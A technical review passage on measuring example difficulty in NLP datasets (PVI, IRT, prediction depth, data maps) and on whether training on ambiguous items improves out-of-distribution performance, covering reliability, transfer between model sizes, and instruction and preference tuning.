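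Pointwise V-information (PVI), which Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta introduced in 2022, measures how much the input helps a model predict the label. It requires one model fine-tuned in the normal way and a "null" model fine-tuned on the same labels with the inputs left blank:

PVI = log₂ p(gold label, given the input) − log₂ p(gold label, from the null model)

The null model can learn only how common each label is. With three equally common labels, it gives each a probability of 1/3. If the normal model gives the gold label a probability of 0.90, the PVI is 1.43 bits, and if it gives 0.05, the PVI is −2.74 bits. A negative value means that the model would have done better without the input, which may indicate a wrong label or a misleading item. PVI is most useful when one label is much more common than the others. If 80% of items are neutral and the model gives "neutral" a probability of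 0.80 on a neutral item, the item's PVI is zero, although the model's confidence looks high. PVI requires training a second model, and Seedat and colleagues left it out of their 2024 tests for this reason.

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing and estimates difficulty from the right and wrong answers of many test-takers. Kordi and colleagues use the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, with language models as the test-takers. The probability that model j answers question i correctly depends on the model's ability θⱼ and the question's difficulty βᵢ:

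P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. Fitting estimates the abilities and difficulties that together best explain all the answers.

Estimating ability and difficulty together matters when different models have answered different questions. Suppose half the models that tried question A got it right, and so did half of those that tried question B. The questions have the same accuracy, but if the models that tried A all had an ability of −1 and those that tried B all had an ability of 1, the formula gives A a difficulty of −1 and B a difficulty of 1.

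But this advantage disappears if every model has answered every question. In one-parameter IRT, questions with equal numbers of correct answers then get equal difficulty estimates, so the ranking is the same as with plain accuracy. Kordi and colleagues fitted each dataset separately and used only the ranking to form their ten bins, so average accuracy would probably have produced nearly the same bins. The main strength of their scores is the number of test-takers, 4,354 to 5,870 models per dataset. They took the answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with test results, so they didn't have to run the models. Many leaderboard entries are probably variants of the same base models, though, so there are fewer independent test-takers than entries. To score a new set of questions this way, someone would have to run many models first.

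Prediction depth works for both training items and held-out items. A deep network processes an input in a series of layers, and Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measure how many layers it takes to settle on an answer. At each layer, they compare the network's internal representation of the item with those of the training items and find the 30 closest matches. The most common label among those 30 is the layer's answer. With cₖ as the answer at layer k and ŷ as the network's final prediction,

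prediction depth = the smallest layer l such that cₖ = ŷ for every k ≥ l

The depth is 0 if the raw input already gives the final answer. The method needs only one trained network, but it has to store and search the representations of the whole training set at every layer.

The formula for prediction depth does not include the item's own gold label, so it can score unlabelled items. It measures how much processing the model's answer takes, not whether the answer is right. Baldock and colleagues found that predictions with a low depth were more often correct on average, but they also found pictures on which many separately trained networks settled early on the same answer, which contradicted the gold label. They tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear how well prediction depth works for language models.

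### How well scores repeat and agree

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on WinoGrande with five random seeds and found that confidence and variability each had an average correlation of 0.75 or higher between runs. This is good enough for an overview of a dataset, but many individual items can still move between regions. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that the most ambiguous thirds from two runs share about 69% of their items, compared with 33% by chance. This is only a rough guide because real scores are more skewed.

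Averaging several runs makes the scores more stable. If single runs have a correlation of r, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives the expected correlation between two averages of k runs each:

rₖ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For r = 0.75, the formula gives 0.90 with three runs and 0.94 with five. It also fits the results of Toneva and colleagues, whose forgetting counts had an average correlation of 0.892 between single runs. From that correlation, the formula predicts 0.976 with five runs, which is the value they measured.

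Even when the correlation is high, single items can have large errors. Kwok and colleagues trained an image network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared scores averaged over different sets of five runs. The median item moved 1,500 to 5,000 places in the ranking of 50,000 pictures, or 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score. When the researchers divided the dataset into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of the items changed halves. Hard items generally varied more between runs than easy ones, so the ranking is least reliable for the items researchers usually most want to identify.

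Kwok and colleagues also tested whether ten difficulty scores, including AUM, forgetting counts, GraNd and EL2N, measure different things. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions in a large set of measurements. A single dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation, and all ten scores contributed to it almost equally. Using this shared dimension as a score did not reduce the noise between runs, so spare computing power is better used for more runs than for more scores.

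The 85% figure doesn't show that there is only one kind of difficulty. All ten scores were for training items, and several are calculated from the same output probabilities. Variability was not one of the ten, and Kwok and colleagues leave open how it relates to the shared dimension.

Scores from different procedures can agree much less closely. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, so repeating a prediction with different parts switched off gives a range of probabilities. Swayamdipta and colleagues calculated confidence and variability from such repeated predictions on WinoGrande's development set and compared them with the usual values from training. The correlation was about 0.45 for confidence and 0.39 for variability. They present this as support for their measures, since dropout is an established way to estimate uncertainty. However, a correlation of 0.45 means that one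 measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the other. Some of the gap may arise because the model behind the data map had trained on the development set, while the dropout model had not.

In 2024, Seedat and colleagues compared how consistently different scores ranked examples across runs, mostly on images. The most stable methods, which include confidence and AUM, used probabilities, logits, losses or the distance to typical examples. Methods of the same type did not differ significantly in how well they detected hard examples, so the type of score matters more than the choice between similar scores.

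Changing the model's architecture has a systematic effect on difficulty scores that averaging over runs can't remove. Kwok and colleagues could tell whether a set of scores came from ResNet-20 or VGG-16, two kinds of image network, using the scores of only eight pictures. With most types of score, they identified the network perfectly. Baldock and colleagues found that prediction depth was highly consistent across seeds and architectures, but it agreed better between two convolutional networks, which process images in a similar way, than between a convolutional network and a plain network without convolutions.

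### Scoring with a small model to train a larger one

The original cartography procedure trains the same large model twice, once to make the map and once on the selected items. Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2025), in *FTFT*, tested whether a smaller model could make the map. They used various reference models to select the most ambiguous third of MultiNLI and of a hate speech detection dataset, then trained a large model on each selection. They counted the transfer from reference model to large model as successful if the large model did at least about as well on out-of-distribution tests as it did after ordinary training on all the data.

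Most transfers worked, even between models with different kinds of pretraining. Smaller and larger versions of the same model also selected similar items, overlapping only slightly less than two seeds of one model did. But the reference model has to be reasonably good at the task. The table shows results for DeBERTaV3-large, a model with 304 million parameters, on the first round of AdversarialNLI, a test set written to fool models.

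| Reference model | Its own accuracy on MultiNLI | Items neither ambiguous nor hard-to-learn | Large model's accuracy on AdversarialNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 67.3% | 38% | 42.5% |
| ELECTRA-small | 82.1% | 47% | 50.7% |
| BERT-large | 86.3% | 63% | 62.0% |
| DeBERTaV3-small | 87.8% | 62% | 60.1% |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 90.0% | 64% | 59.7% |

Transfers from TinyBERT and ELECTRA-small failed, but in-distribution accuracy did not reveal the failures. With items selected by ELECTRA-small, the large model scored 90.8% on MultiNLI, slightly higher than with any other reference model. BERT-large gave the best result although it was not the most accurate reference model, so beyond a certain level, higher accuracy in the reference model doesn't necessarily produce a better map.

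Du and colleagues attribute the failures to how weak models learn. A weak model needs several epochs to learn the simple items, so their probabilities rise slowly and their variability is high. It never learns the difficult items, whose probabilities stay low. Its "ambiguous" third therefore contains many items that are easy for a better model. A stronger model gets the simple items right almost immediately and learns the difficult ones gradually, so the difficult items have low confidence and high variability.

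This explanation also suggests a way to check a reference model without training the large model. With a good reference model, the ambiguous third and the hard-to-learn third overlap heavily, so many items belong to neither. If the overlap were complete, 67% of the dataset would be outside both. The successful reference models in the table left 62% to 64% outside both, while the two that failed left less than 50%.

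Using a small reference model by itself adds computation compared with training the large model once. Mapping MultiNLI with DeBERTaV3-small takes about 14% as much compute as ordinary training of the large model. But the large model learns faster from the selected items, so its training can be stopped early. This reduces the total compute to about 52% of ordinary training, or about a quarter of the original two-run procedure.

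However, Du and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking performance on development data from the out-of-distribution datasets. A team without such data would need another stopping rule, and the savings might differ. The study also covered only classification, so it doesn't show whether maps transfer between models that generate text.

These results are compatible with the effects of architecture that Kwok and colleagues found, because selecting a third of a large dataset still works even if many individual scores are wrong. But claiming that a particular item is hard for a particular model requires scores from that model.

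### Which score to use

For selecting training data, confidence and variability are sensible defaults because they need only one training run and are fairly consistent across runs. AUM is a good alternative when most items have a confidence close to 1. A smaller reference model is fine if it passes the overlap check. For finding wrong labels, AUM or confidence can flag items that may be mislabeled, but a person should read them before removing any.

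Choosing hard test questions requires a score for held-out items, such as MDL or IRT difficulty. A data map covers questions its model has trained on, so they are no longer a fair test of that model. IRT is the better choice when answers from many models already exist. MDL suits new questions better, if there is enough labelled data and the scoring models can do the task. If the labels are very unbalanced, PVI is worth the extra model it requires. Prediction depth is the only one of these scores that can be computed for questions without gold labels.

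One run is usually enough to select a large subset, though a second run with a different seed is useful for checking how much the selection changes. Scores that a paper reports or releases should be averaged over at least three runs, preferably five. Claims about single items or exact ranks need more than five runs and a measure of how much each item's score varies. All runs should use the same architecture and number of epochs, or differences between models will look like noise.

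Difficulty scores also become outdated as models improve. Kordi and colleagues tested their IRT difficulties on Qwen3 models, which they had not used to estimate the scores, and accuracy still fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest. The order of difficulty can therefore carry over to newer models, at least for a while, but the size of the differences may not. By the IRT formula, a model with an ability of 1 correctly answers 73% of questions with a difficulty of 0 and 27% of those with a difficulty of 2, while a model with an ability of 6 correctly answers 99.8% and 98.2%.

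The MDL scores of Hase and colleagues come from models released in 2023, and a question that was hard for those models may be easy for current ones. Researchers who publish scores should therefore name the models they used. Before reusing old scores, a researcher can run a current model on a sample of the items scored easiest and hardest. If its accuracy is about the same on both groups, the old scores no longer separate easy items from hard ones for that model.

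## Training on one region of the map and testing on new data

A data map shows how well a model fitted each item. To find out which items are worth training on, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on single regions of their maps. A model trained on only the most ambiguous third of a dataset could do better on out-of-distribution tests than a model trained on all of it. Later studies have had mixed results. Mandal (2025), in *When is dataset cartography ineffective?*, found no such gain in question answering, and Lago and colleagues got results that varied by task.

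### The selection procedure

The 2020 experiments follow these steps:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on the full training set and compute every item's confidence and variability.
2. Rank the items by one of these scores and keep 33% of them.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of RoBERTa-large on the selected items only, with tuned training settings.
4. Test the new model in-distribution and out-of-distribution.
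5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with all the data, with a random third, and with thirds chosen by other selection methods.

Swayamdipta and colleagues describe the third step as training from scratch. The new model starts from RoBERTa's pretrained parameters and doesn't reuse any from the run that produced the map. One modified copy of their released code has instructions for a different experiment, in which the full-data model trains for three more epochs on the ambiguous third of MultiNLI. A gain from that procedure wouldn't show that the ambiguous third is enough by itself, because the model has already trained on every item.

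The random third controls for the amount of data, so if training on the ambiguous third gives better results, the difference must come from which items are in the subset. The comparison with all the data is more practical, because a team that already has the full dataset needs a reason to leave most of it out.

Comparing variability with other selection methods tests whether it is better than simpler or older scores. The released code can also rank items by correctness, forgetting count and threshold closeness, a score from Chang and colleagues. Threshold closeness is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the item's confidence. It is highest for items whose average probability is near 0.5, whether or not that probability changes during training.

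Tuning can also affect the comparison, since a learning rate that suits 40,000 items may not suit 13,000. In their later study, Du and colleagues tuned the settings for the full dataset and reused them for the selected subsets, which they point out favours the full-data model.

The procedure also requires a full training run on fully labelled data to make the map, so it saves no annotation work. If the second run uses a third of the data for the same number of epochs, the two runs together take about 133% of the computing time of ordinary training. If the second run has the same number of parameter updates as the first, the total is 200%. With the shorter second run, a team saves computing time only if it trains at least two models on the selected items. The map and two short runs together take as much computing time as about 1.67 full runs, compared with 2 full runs to train both models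 on all the data.

### What the 2020 experiments found

For WinoGrande, the out-of-distribution test was a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge with 424 items. The last column of the table gives the differences in accuracy as numbers of answers.

| Training data | Accuracy on the Winograd Schema Challenge | Difference from all data, in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most ambiguous third | 87.6% | +7 |
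| All data | 86.0% | – |
| Random third | 85.6% | −2 |
| Most confident third | 83.9% | −9 |

On WinoGrande's own test questions, the model trained on the ambiguous third scored 78.7%, one point below the 79.7% scored by the model trained on all the data. On the Winograd questions, the model trained on a random third did almost as well as the one trained on the full dataset, which suggests that much of WinoGrande was redundant for this test.

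The gain was larger for QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences. The test data came from Adversarial SQuAD, a version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) that adds misleading sentences to the short passages the questions are about. In an example from Mandal, the question is which year the Denver Broncos won their third Super Bowl title. The added sentence says that the "Dallas Buccaneers" won a "Champ Bowl" title for the third time in 1990, and a small model answered 1990.

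On this test, models trained on the ambiguous third of QNLI scored 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for all the data and 78.3% for a random third. More data helped when the examples were chosen at random, but training on the ambiguous third worked better than training on the full dataset.

For SNLI and MultiNLI, Swayamdipta and colleagues used the handcrafted NLI Diagnostics set as the out-of-distribution test, and again concluded that ambiguous items contributed the most to out-of-distribution performance. Training on these items usually lowers in-distribution performance slightly. Sar-Shalom and Schwartz (2023) repeated the selection on SNLI with a different model in *Curating Datasets for Better Performance with Example Training Dynamics*, and accuracy on SNLI's own test set fell from 91.9% to 91.0%.

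The new test data for both WinoGrande and QNLI resembled the training data. The Winograd Schema Challenge has the same kind of question as WinoGrande. Adversarial SQuAD modifies passages from SQuAD, the source of QNLI, so it mostly tests whether a model can ignore distracting sentences. Success on these tests is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model would do on data from an entirely different source.

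### How strong the evidence is

The result on the Winograd Schema Challenge is the weaker of the two, because the gain over training on the full dataset is only about seven correct answers. With 424 questions, an accuracy of 87% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, the same size as the gain. Averaging over several runs reduces the noise from random seeds but not this error, because every run uses the same 424 questions.

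The standard error of a single score is only a rough guide here because both models answer the same questions. A more precise test uses only the questions on which they disagree. Suppose the models disagree on 41 questions and the one trained on ambiguous items is right on 24 of them, which gives it a lead of seven. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time. If the models disagreed on only nine questions and split them eight to one, the lead would still be seven, but the probability would be about 4%. The two cases can't be told apart from the accuracies alone, so anyone repeating the experiment should save each model's answer to every question.

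Adversarial SQuAD has 5,324 items, so the gain of 2.2 points corresponds to about 117 answers. If the items are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, and the gain is about three times that. The items are probably not fully independent, since several can come from the same passage, which would make the real uncertainty somewhat larger. The gain is still much better evidence than the Winograd result.

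The evidence that ambiguous items are more useful than random ones is stronger than the evidence for discarding the rest. On Adversarial SQuAD, training on the ambiguous third scored 5.6 points higher than training on a random third. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, the difference was 2.0 points, or eight to nine answers, which could be due to chance.

The SNLI and MultiNLI scores need more caution because they are the best of three runs. On average, the best of three runs is about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This makes little difference to a comparison if all the methods vary equally between runs, but it favours a method with less stable results. If two methods are equally good on average but their scores have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 points, picking the best test score of three adds about 0.4 points to the first and 1.3 to the second, so the second appears almost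 a point better. Choosing the run by its score on separate development data reduces this problem, but the mean and spread of all the runs are more informative.

### Why the most ambiguous items are not enough

Training on the most ambiguous items failed when too few were selected. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on 17% or less of WinoGrande, chosen by highest variability, the model stayed at chance, which is 50% on a task with two options.

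The researchers then replaced a tenth of the 17% subset (roughly 680 of about 6,800 items) with easy-to-learn items, and the model learned the task. The subset stayed the same size, so a shortage of data can't explain the original failure. Easy items seem to help the model start learning, even though training only on them leads to poor results on new data.

A plausible explanation is that a model needs some items that move its parameters in a consistent direction. When fine-tuning starts, the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a prediction, is usually new and randomly initialized. Easy items tend to share simple patterns, so the parameter changes they cause add up. The most ambiguous items may have less in common, so the changes they cause could partly cancel out. The replacement experiment is good evidence that easy items help with optimization (finding parameters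 that fit the training data), but it doesn't establish this mechanism.

A third of a dataset can also be too little to train on. Sar-Shalom and Schwartz trained DeBERTa-large on the most ambiguous third of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. It averaged 63.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 87.0% when trained on all the data. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have done nearly as well. The ambiguous third had only about 3,100 questions, less than half as many as the WinoGrande subset on which training failed.

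Sar-Shalom and Schwartz avoided the problem by keeping every item, including the easy ones, and repeating the most ambiguous quarter so that each of those items appeared three times. Ambiguous items then made up half of the training set. With variability computed as usual from consecutive epochs of one run, this version reached 86.5% on BoolQ. The same kind of score therefore gave very different results depending on whether the remaining items stayed in the training set. The version with copies also contained many more distinct questions, so the BoolQ comparison isolates the effect of easy items less cleanly than the replacement experiment on WinoGrande does.

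This kind of failure is easy to detect during training because the loss stays near the value for a model that gives every label equal probability. On a balanced task, that value is ln 2 (about 0.69) with two labels and ln 3 (about 1.10) with three. Large models sometimes fail in this way on small datasets with one random seed and succeed with another, so a researcher should try several seeds before attributing the failure to the choice of examples. If every seed fails, replacing a tenth of the subset with easy examples is a sensible next step.

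### Why ambiguous items might help

Lago and colleagues mention one proposed explanation, which is that ambiguous items tend to be near the decision boundary, where the model's label changes from one to another. Suppose a model has to learn a cut-off between small and large numbers, and the true cut-off is 5. Training on 1, 2, 9 and 10 allows any cut-off between 2 and 9, while training on 4.9 and 5.1 narrows the range to between those two numbers. Items near the boundary therefore give more information about its exact position, which can matter for unfamiliar inputs.

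The same example shows a weakness of training only on such items. If 4.9 has the wrong label, the cut-off moves to the wrong place, and there are no other small numbers to correct it. A language model must also learn which features matter before it can place a boundary, and clear cases may make this easier. That would fit the failure of training on the smallest ambiguous subsets.

The other main explanation involves shortcuts, features that predict the label in one dataset without being part of the task. SNLI has many shortcuts. Mandal cites a 2018 experiment in which a model given only the hypothesis from each pair labelled 67% of the pairs correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. One reason is that crowd workers often used negation when they wrote contradictions, so a model can learn to associate words such as "not" with that label.

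*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) suggests that ambiguous items include many counterexamples to such shortcuts. A model learns the shortcut early, so it soon gives a high probability to the correct labels of items that follow it. The counterexamples take more epochs to learn, so the probabilities of their correct labels start low and rise later, which gives these items high variability. Selecting the ambiguous third then makes the shortcut less reliable in the training data. Suppose 90 of 100 hypotheses with a negation are contradictions. If the selection keeps all ten counterexamples and only 20 of the 90 that follow the pattern, 67% of the remaining hypotheses with a negation are contradictions, down from 90%.

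*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) provides some indirect evidence for this explanation. It describes an experiment with a weak model, expected to rely heavily on shortcuts, that was trained on MultiNLI. Items the model got right with certainty were in the easy-to-learn region of its map, and those it was uncertain about were mostly in the ambiguous region. Those it got wrong with certainty, which are the most likely counterexamples, were in the hard-to-learn region. This fits the explanation if a stronger model eventually learns the counterexamples, which would move them into the ambiguous region. But the groups and the map both come from the same model's probabilities, so they would overlap somewhat even if the model used no shortcuts.

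To build WANLI, Liu and colleagues took examples from the most ambiguous quarter of MultiNLI, had GPT-3 write new pairs with similar reasoning patterns, and had crowd workers revise and label them. The resulting dataset of 107,885 pairs had fewer known shortcuts than MultiNLI. Models trained on it did better on eight out-of-distribution test sets than models trained on MultiNLI, which is about four times as large. These results fit the shortcut explanation, but WANLI also differs from MultiNLI in its text, labels and filtering, so the gain can't be attributed to ambiguity alone.

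The 2020 selection experiments don't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that ambiguous items will be more useful than random or easy ones. The large gain on Adversarial SQuAD slightly favours the shortcut explanation, because the added sentences are meant to mislead models that rely on matching words. But a better-placed boundary could also help a model reject those sentences. The replacement experiment concerns whether the model can learn at all, so it doesn't explain why a model that does learn performs better on new data.

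The forgetting count would allow a more direct test. A model should repeatedly forget items near the boundary, because small changes to its parameters can flip its predictions on them. Once it has learned counterexamples to a shortcut, it should more often keep classifying them correctly. Researchers could train on equal-sized groups of each type, with the same share of easy items added, and compare the results on new data. They would need to record predictions more than once per epoch to separate the groups reliably.

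## Whether the gain from ambiguous examples holds on other tasks

On most other tasks researchers have tried, training on the most ambiguous third of a dataset has not clearly beaten training on a random third. The main exceptions are tasks close to the original ones. In Du and colleagues' experiments on language inference and hate speech, models trained on the ambiguous third usually did at least about as well on new data as models trained on the full dataset, provided that the model used to make the map was good enough.

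Three other studies tested the method on tasks less like the original ones. Mandal trained a small model to answer questions about short passages. Wenderoth (2024), in *Diagnosing Medical Datasets with Training Dynamics*, used medical exam questions. Lago and colleagues tried sentiment analysis, part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing. The table shows their scores on out-of-distribution tests, in percent.

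| Study | Model | Training data | Test | Ambiguous third | Random third | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal | ELECTRA-small | SQuAD | AddSent | 45.7 | 48.0 | 53.7 |
| Mandal | ELECTRA-small | SQuAD | AddOneSent | 56.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Wenderoth | RoBERTa-large | Medical exams | 59 British exam questions | 22.0 | 20.3 | 30.5 |
| Lago and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | SST-5 (film reviews) | Yelp reviews | 53.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
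| Lago and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | English sentences, tagging | Separate treebank | 93.1 | 93.5 | 94.4 |
| Lago and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | English sentences, parsing | Separate treebank | 92.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |

The ambiguous third beat the random third in two of the six rows and never beat the full dataset. One of those two wins, in the medical row, was by a single question.

### Answering questions about a passage

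Mandal's result is the most surprising, because AddSent and AddOneSent are the two parts of Adversarial SQuAD, the test on which Swayamdipta and colleagues found their largest gain, using QNLI as the training data. AddOneSent uses a misleading sentence chosen at random from those that people have approved.

Mandal reports two scores for each test. Exact match, used in the table, counts an answer as correct only if it has the same words as a gold answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The ambiguous third did worse than the random third on both scores, on both adversarial sets and on SQuAD's own validation set. The hard-to-learn third had a slightly higher F1 than the random third on one adversarial set (56.6 against 55.1) but a lower exact match (45.7 against 48.0), probably because the model finds the right part of the passage more often but marks too many or too few words.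 Mandal labels this set AddOneSent, but the full-data scores in Mandal's table for it match those given for AddSent earlier in the paper, so the captions of the two adversarial tables were probably swapped.

This experiment differs greatly from the 2020 one in model size and task. It used ELECTRA-small, which has about 14 million parameters, while the 2020 experiment used RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million. A QNLI model judges a single sentence, whereas a SQuAD model has to mark the answer in the whole passage, choosing between the true answer and the misleading one.

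Mandal suggests that SQuAD's shortcuts are subtler than SNLI's and that its training dynamics vary too much for the regions to be distinct. The shortcut explanation is hard to reconcile with QNLI, which uses SQuAD's questions and passages and where matching words probably helps in the same way. The model's size seems at least as likely a cause. In Du and colleagues' experiments, ELECTRA-small was one of the two models whose maps were too poor to select useful data.

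Training RoBERTa-large on SQuAD, or ELECTRA-small on a dataset where the method is known to work, would help separate the effect of model size from that of the task. Mandal mapped SNLI with ELECTRA-small but did not train on the map's regions, so the experiment has no case in which this model and code produced a gain. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Medical exams

Wenderoth used the same model as the 2020 study and a training set of 182,822 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The paper calls the dataset MedQA, but its size and its use of Indian entrance exams match MedMCQA. The out-of-distribution test had 59 questions from a British exam for general practitioners.

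The model trained on the ambiguous third answered 13 questions correctly, compared with 12 for the random third and 18 for the full dataset. RoBERTa-large without medical training answered 15 correctly, the score expected from guessing. The standard error of each score is more than three answers, so this test cannot rank the methods. The in-distribution test has 6,150 questions and is far more precise. On that test, the ambiguous and random thirds scored almost the same, 33.0% and 33.4%, and the full dataset scored only 36.1%.

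The model had barely learned the subject. Over 20 epochs, its training accuracy rose to 87.7%, while its validation accuracy started at 31.7% and never passed 35.8%. It was memorising answers, so an item's confidence mostly reflected how quickly the model had memorised it. Stopping after five epochs didn't help, because the points on the map were then too close together to separate. Wenderoth concludes that training dynamics are meaningful only if the model learns from the data and doesn't simply overfit to it. This means the map has to be made with a model that can do the task on questions it wasn't trained on. Du and colleagues also found this when they varied the model that made the map.

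### Sentiment, tagging and parsing

This explanation does not account for the failure on SST-5, a set of film review sentences that people rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. RoBERTa-large trained on the full dataset did about as well on Yelp reviews (57.1%) as on SST-5's own test set (58.1%), so something it learned carried over. But when trained on the most ambiguous third, it scored 3.6 points lower on Yelp than when trained on a random third. It scored 57.3% on Yelp when trained on the third with the highest confidence and 58.9% when trained on the third with the highest correctness, both slightly higher than with the full dataset.

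One reason may be that the choice between adjacent ratings, such as "negative" and "very negative", is partly a matter of taste. People may therefore also disagree about many of the items whose predictions fluctuate, and training on those items teaches the model little about the boundary between ratings. The subset is also small. SST-5 has about 8,500 training sentences, so a third of it is slightly smaller than the BoolQ subset on which training failed in Sar-Shalom and Schwartz's experiments.

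Lago and colleagues repeated the experiments in Spanish and French with a multilingual model, using existing collections of parsed sentences and machine translations of SST-5. The table compares the ambiguous third with the random third on the out-of-distribution tests.

| Task | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 53.0 against 56.6 | 47.5 against 49.1 | 20.0 against 46.0 |
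| Tagging | 93.1 against 93.5 | 91.2 against 92.2 | 92.8 against 94.7 |
| Parsing | 92.1 against 91.6 | 81.9 against 81.2 | 84.4 against 83.5 |

Training on the ambiguous third gave worse results for sentiment and tagging but better results for parsing in all three languages. The study doesn't report results for several seeds, so the agreement between languages is the best available evidence that the parsing gain is real. The French sentiment score was exactly 20.0%, which a model would get on a balanced five-label test by always giving the same label, so that run almost certainly collapsed and is weak evidence about ambiguous examples in general.

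Even in parsing, the gain may not have come from variability. The third of training examples with the lowest confidence did about as well as the ambiguous third (92.1% in English, 81.5% in Spanish and 84.3% in French), while the third with the highest confidence did worse in all three languages (88.7%, 79.9% and 77.2%).

Sentences that a parser learns easily are probably short, so the easiest third of the sentences can contain far less than a third of the words. Comparing subsets with equal numbers of words would show whether the gain comes from ambiguity or just from longer sentences.

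Lago and colleagues also trained on synthetic data, which language models had written and labelled. The ambiguous third had no consistent advantage, and the third with the highest correctness tended to do best. Wrong labels are a likely reason, because correctness measures how often the model's prediction matches the label, and mislabelled examples probably score lower on it. The tagging data from Olmo-3 7B, one of the weaker generators, fits this explanation. On the out-of-distribution test, training on the most confident third gave a score of 80.4% in English, against 74.9% for all the data. In Spanish the scores were 79.7% and 58.2%, and in French 70.2% and 58.8%.

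### Selected items as a second round of training

Some studies train a model on ordinary data and then continue training on selected items. In *inoculation by fine-tuning*, these items come from a challenge set that the model does badly on. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) proposes using cartography to improve this method, which is a different use from the 2020 one. Once a model has trained on part of a challenge set, the rest of that set is no longer an out-of-distribution test, so a better score on it wouldn't contradict Mandal's result.

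Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2025), in *SOI Matters*, grouped items by the model's pattern of right and wrong predictions over ten epochs, with separate groups for items it always got right, never learned, forgot, learned early or learned late. They trained models on pairs of tasks, data sources or languages, then trained them for four more epochs on items that stayed in the same group whether the model trained on one task or two, leaving out those it always got right.

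The second round raised eight of the 18 reported out-of-distribution scores, lowered nine and left one unchanged. The average change was less than 0.1 points. The researchers had compared six selection rules and kept the one with the best average on the out-of-distribution tests for pairs of tasks, so the results on those tests favour that rule. The average gain on those tests was 0.4 points. The other 12 scores, which the researchers did not use to choose the rule, fell slightly on average.

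### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on instructions paired with good responses. Qin and colleagues selected such data for LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in medicine, law and finance. They used the length-normalised probability of the response to compute confidence and variability, rescaled both so that the lowest value in the pool is 0 and the highest is 1, and ranked the items by

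score = 0.5 C + 0.5 V − 0.2 (|C − median of C| + |V − median of V|)

where C is the rescaled confidence and V the rescaled variability. The last term penalises extreme items, but it never outweighs the others. Below the median, each unit of confidence adds 0.7 to the score, and above it each unit still adds 0.3. The same holds for variability. The rule therefore prefers items that the model is unsure of at first and then learns, and it ranks items with persistently low confidence near the bottom. The ambiguous third of a standard map has no such preference for high confidence.

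In medicine, the method obtained expert answers for 30% of the pool and trained on half of those. Averaged over five medical tests and five seeds, accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 48.6% for training on a random 15% of the pool and 53.1% for training on all of it. The method also uses a small network to predict which unlabelled items are worth annotating, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the map. A variant that chose the 30% at random but kept the same final ranking scored 51.0%, so most of the gain over random selection came from the map.

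The gains were 3.3 points in finance and 9.2 in law, but the legal average is misleading because most of it came from one of the three tests. That test rose from 41.8% to 66.8%, while another gained 2.7 points and the third didn't change. In finance, the selected subset also beat the full dataset by 19 points, but a random 15% beat it by 16, so training on all the financial data clearly had some other problem.

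These are the best results so far for a map-based score on language models, and they are more convincing than most of the others here because they use several seeds. But they support a different claim from the 2020 one. The score does not select the purely ambiguous region, and the tests come from the same domains as the training data, so they don't measure out-of-distribution performance.

### Preference tuning

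After instruction tuning, developers often train a model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied how difficult pairs affect a common method called direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, DPO computes a margin:

m = β [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))]

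Here w is the preferred response and l the rejected one, π is the probability under the current model, π₀ is the probability under the model before DPO, and β is a constant. The loss is log(1 + e^−m), so training pushes the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one.

To measure difficulty, Gao and colleagues split the data in half, trained a model on each half and computed its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the results. Difficult pairs have a high held-out loss, which makes them closer to the hard-to-learn region of a map than to the ambiguous one.

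They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two preference datasets. With the same training recipe, the models did better when trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs than when trained on all of them. The order of the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones. The best share of the data to keep depended on the model. For Qwen-2.5 models, it rose from 64% with 3 billion parameters to 81% with 14 billion.

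Selecting easy pairs raised Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%. Some of that gap may have other causes, since the 12.5% comes from an earlier paper's training run and the selected data made responses longer. Corrected for length, the win rates were 15.1% and 27.1%.

Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs are beyond the model's capacity and are not simply errors. Their evidence is that swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the most difficult 40% of pairs didn't help. But the swap should help only if more than half of those pairs were mislabelled. If a quarter were, it would correct that quarter and spoil the rest. The experiment rules out the possibility that most of these pairs are mislabelled, but a sizeable minority could be.

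### Reinforcement learning

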